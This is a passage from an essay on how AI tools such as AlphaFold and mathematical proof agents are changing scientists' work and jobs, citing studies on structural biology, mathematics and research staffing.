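The number of structures is also an imperfect measure of demand for people, because AlphaFold has made part of the work easier. X-ray data don't contain everything needed to calculate a structure, so scientists usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used it for just under half of the crystal structures that had no similar protein in the archive. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points, as scientists began starting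 from predicted structures.

Suppose solving a protein structure used to take 1,000 hours, including 100 to calculate the shape. If AlphaFold halves those 100 hours, a lab that solves ten structures a year saves 500 hours but still needs 9,500. Hill and Stein have no staffing data, so their results don't show whether labs employ fewer people.

### Comparative advantage

In a summary of the Nature article, Liu draws a broader lesson from the University of Virginia study of AlphaFold. AI still can't predict many proteins accurately, so scientists can turn to problems where people have a comparative advantage. This means working on what they do best relative to AI, even if AI is better at everything.

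Suppose a lab can solve one easy protein in a year or one hard protein in two years, and either structure is worth 100 points to other scientists. Without AlphaFold, the lab should choose easy proteins, because they earn 100 points a year instead of 50. Now suppose a free AlphaFold prediction provides 90 of the 100 points for an easy protein, but only 20 for a hard one. An experiment then adds 10 points a year if the protein is easy, and 80 points over two years, or 40 a year, if it is hard. The lab should switch to hard proteins, although it is no better at solving them than before.

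Hill and Stein tested whether labs had made this switch. AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score out of 100. If labs had switched, the average score of the proteins that scientists solved should have fallen. It fell by only about one point, whereas scores typically varied by more than ten points between proteins. In a working paper that Hill and Stein cite as a contrast, Jerry Qian found that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists did move away from those that AlphaFold predicted very well. Qian's result is close to the finding Liu describes, though Liu doesn't say who wrote the Virginia study.

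Mohnen and Gans found more experiments on the proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. They compared 530,495 proteins according to how much of each one AlphaFold had predicted with high confidence. For proteins with full coverage, deposits rose by 41% because of AlphaFold, and repeat experiments on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of new proteins didn't increase. (The 41% comes from comparing proteins with each other, so the field's total output could still have been flat.)

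This makes sense if people's comparative advantage lies in certain questions rather than certain proteins. AlphaFold can supply the basic shape of a well-predicted protein, making it easier for labs to study how that shape changes when a drug binds. The extra structures in Mohnen and Gans's data were often of this kind. Sun, Choi and Yin, who tracked 245,396 structures, conclude instead that AlphaFold shifted researchers' attention towards more novel proteins. The studies disagree about which experiments scientists chose, but none found that experiments were disappearing.

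### How a prediction creates more experiments

Predictions can also lead to experiments in other fields. The biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the previously unsolved structure of a sperm protein, and Pauli's team used the prediction to hypothesise that three sperm proteins join together to recognise the egg. The team then had to run more experiments to test this.

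Hill and Stein found signs of the same thing across biology. They compared research on proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with research on those that did, leaving out papers about structure itself. Publications on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others. Early drug testing on these proteins didn't show a similar rise, perhaps because biologists first have to find out what the proteins do. Hill told Kellogg Insight (*What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?*, 2026) that fully automating any single task would hardly affect the rate of drug discovery "because there are so many bottlenecks".

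AlphaFold may have increased demand for some people who code. Hill and Stein cite Gabriel Cavalli's study of academic labs that were working on protein prediction when the first version of AlphaFold came out in 2018. Labs run by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists. But this was long before coding agents, and a similar lab today might give the same work to one.

AlphaFold is therefore a good guide to what happens when AI takes over one well-defined step and the steps around it still need people. It is less useful for predicting what will happen to a PhD student whose job is mostly cleaning data, running regressions and drawing charts, because an agent can do several of those steps in a row.

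### Can AI have a new idea?

Anton Korinek forecast that AI would affect mathematicians within a year, and it did so within months. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a mathematician at Anthropic announced in July that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain functions can be reversed. These results also test Jonathan Oppenheim's claim that AI could not come up with a truly new insight.

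On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours and that a computer checked the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, followed in November.

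So AI can solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Oppenheim was wrong, at least about mathematics, if he meant that AI could only rearrange what experts already knew how to do. He may instead have meant that AI can't open up a new way of thinking about a subject, which is harder to settle.

Some mathematicians told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that AI's results had not opened significant new areas of theory. The newspaper added that AI has plenty of opportunities in mathematics because people haven't directly worked on many open problems for years. That might explain successes on obscure problems, but not on Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis, which attracted a great deal of effort. The mathematicians could still be right about new theory. It usually takes years to tell whether an idea has opened a new area, and most of these results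 are only a few months old.

The origin of the idea for the Navier–Stokes solution is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and the agents did the rest. That would be closer to the partnership Karu Sankaralingam recommended to Nature than to AI having the insight alone.

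Mathematics may be an unusually favourable subject for AI. Mol (2026) argues in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* that models are most capable in fields where even the hardest questions have clear, verifiable answers. AI companies can train models on such questions by rewarding correct answers. Mol expects theoretical physics and computational biology to be next. If so, Oppenheim's own field is one of the more exposed. However, an expert had already chosen the question for each of the physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra got almost entirely right.

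Nobody has an equally quick test of whether a research question was worth asking. An economist may not know for years whether a new line of research was a good idea, so there is much less data to train a model on. This could be why the AI-written economics papers that Li studied fell short mainly in their ideas.

Scientists already ask AI for ideas. Liao and colleagues found that scientists who were exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. These findings don't show whether ChatGPT's proposals were any good.

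The mathematician Terence Tao thinks AI has moved mathematics from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", according to Marginal Revolution. When proofs are plentiful, mathematicians have more reason to spend their time deciding which results matter and explaining them to each other. Senior scientists can still contribute their judgement, but they can no longer count on being the only ones who can solve the hardest problems.

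### Mathematicians' jobs

AI can transform what mathematicians do without reducing how many of them universities employ. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. This is strong evidence that AI has affected mathematicians' work, as Korinek predicted. But a contribution could be anything from a literature search to a complete proof, and the disclosures don't measure whether universities employ fewer mathematicians.

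Most of the young mathematicians in Brandenberger and colleagues' survey expected AI to make tenure-track jobs harder to get, but their expectations don't show whether there are fewer vacancies. Universities had probably filled most of their posts for autumn 2026 before AI solved the first of these problems, so the first useful employment figures will be for posts that start in autumn 2027. Mathematics departments also need people to teach, which protects jobs even if the departments need less help with proofs.

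In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The Navier–Stokes solution came out within weeks, making the argument outdated as a claim about solving hard problems. It holds up better as a claim about the whole job, which includes supervising students and choosing what to work on.

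### The work that AI adds

AI also creates new work for research groups. Someone has to choose which hypotheses to test from the untested backlog that Codreanu and colleagues found, check the AI's output, and take responsibility for what the group publishes.

Choosing well can be valuable when experiments are expensive. Suppose AI proposes 40 drug targets, four of which are real, and a research group can afford to test only four. Picking at random would find 0.4 real targets on average. A scientist whose picks are right a quarter of the time would find one, 2.5 times as many for the same budget.

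But AI may be better than people at some of these choices. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) includes a task in which people and AI models chose between variants of a protein using output from AlphaFold 3. People with minimal qualifications scored 0.62 and better-qualified people scored 0.74, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, both now out of date, scored 0.90 and 0.92. People with hands-on experience of protein-design AI still did better than the models at working with the tools directly.

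The less qualified people also rated their own success higher, at 4.2 compared with 3.6, even though they had done worse. This is a bad sign for groups that hope to have beginners do the checking. A student who doesn't know an answer is wrong will approve it, and a confident one is less likely to ask for help.

Proof-checking software can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, so nobody has to read thousands of lines to see whether the logic is valid. But a person still has to make sure the statement the software checked is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. That takes much less time than checking the proof, but more understanding of the subject.

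Responsibility is harder to hand over to AI, because a journal or funder that finds a serious error needs somebody to explain and correct it. There is still no settled practice for crediting AI's work. According to Quanta, OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while a declaration signed by thousands of mathematicians reserves credit for people. Mol thinks society will always need experts who can understand and verify AI's answers, because otherwise a small, educated elite with powerful computers could tell everybody else what to believe.

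The need for a person to take responsibility for research is a good reason to keep training scientists, but it may not create many posts, because a principal investigator can take responsibility for the work of AI agents too. Checking the work takes more time than taking responsibility for it, so checking could support more jobs, but those jobs would go mainly to people who already know what a correct result looks like.

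### Is there new work for juniors?

Juniors are probably best suited to the added work in the wet lab. If AI suggests more candidate proteins, somebody has to make and test them, and the newest scientists already do much of this work. They can learn it under supervision, and a failed experiment is often easier to notice than a wrong number in a table. In *Why AI is not replacing scientists* (Fullerton, 2026), three postdocs at the University of Waterloo similarly advise students to get hands-on experience in the lab and in the field, to show that they have skills "that can't be automated".

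The postdocs also expect automated data processing to give researchers more time for hypotheses and experiments, and Goh and colleagues expect much the same in bioinformatics. But that doesn't help a student who was hired to process data.

Even in an experimental field, experienced people seem to have gained more from AI. *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) compared structural biologists with other life scientists before and after AlphaFold 2. The structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10% more citations. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as others to use AlphaFold successfully, and lead authors on protein structure papers became more experienced on average.

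The rise in experience could mean that junior scientists were finding it harder to lead projects, or that established scientists from other fields had started publishing protein structures now that AlphaFold made this easier. In either case, it is unclear how many students and postdocs worked on the projects without leading them.

A research group may use what it saves on data analysis to hire an experimenter, but the person who would have done the analysis may not have the skills for the new job. Someone who spent a four-year PhD writing scripts would first have to learn laboratory techniques such as protein purification.
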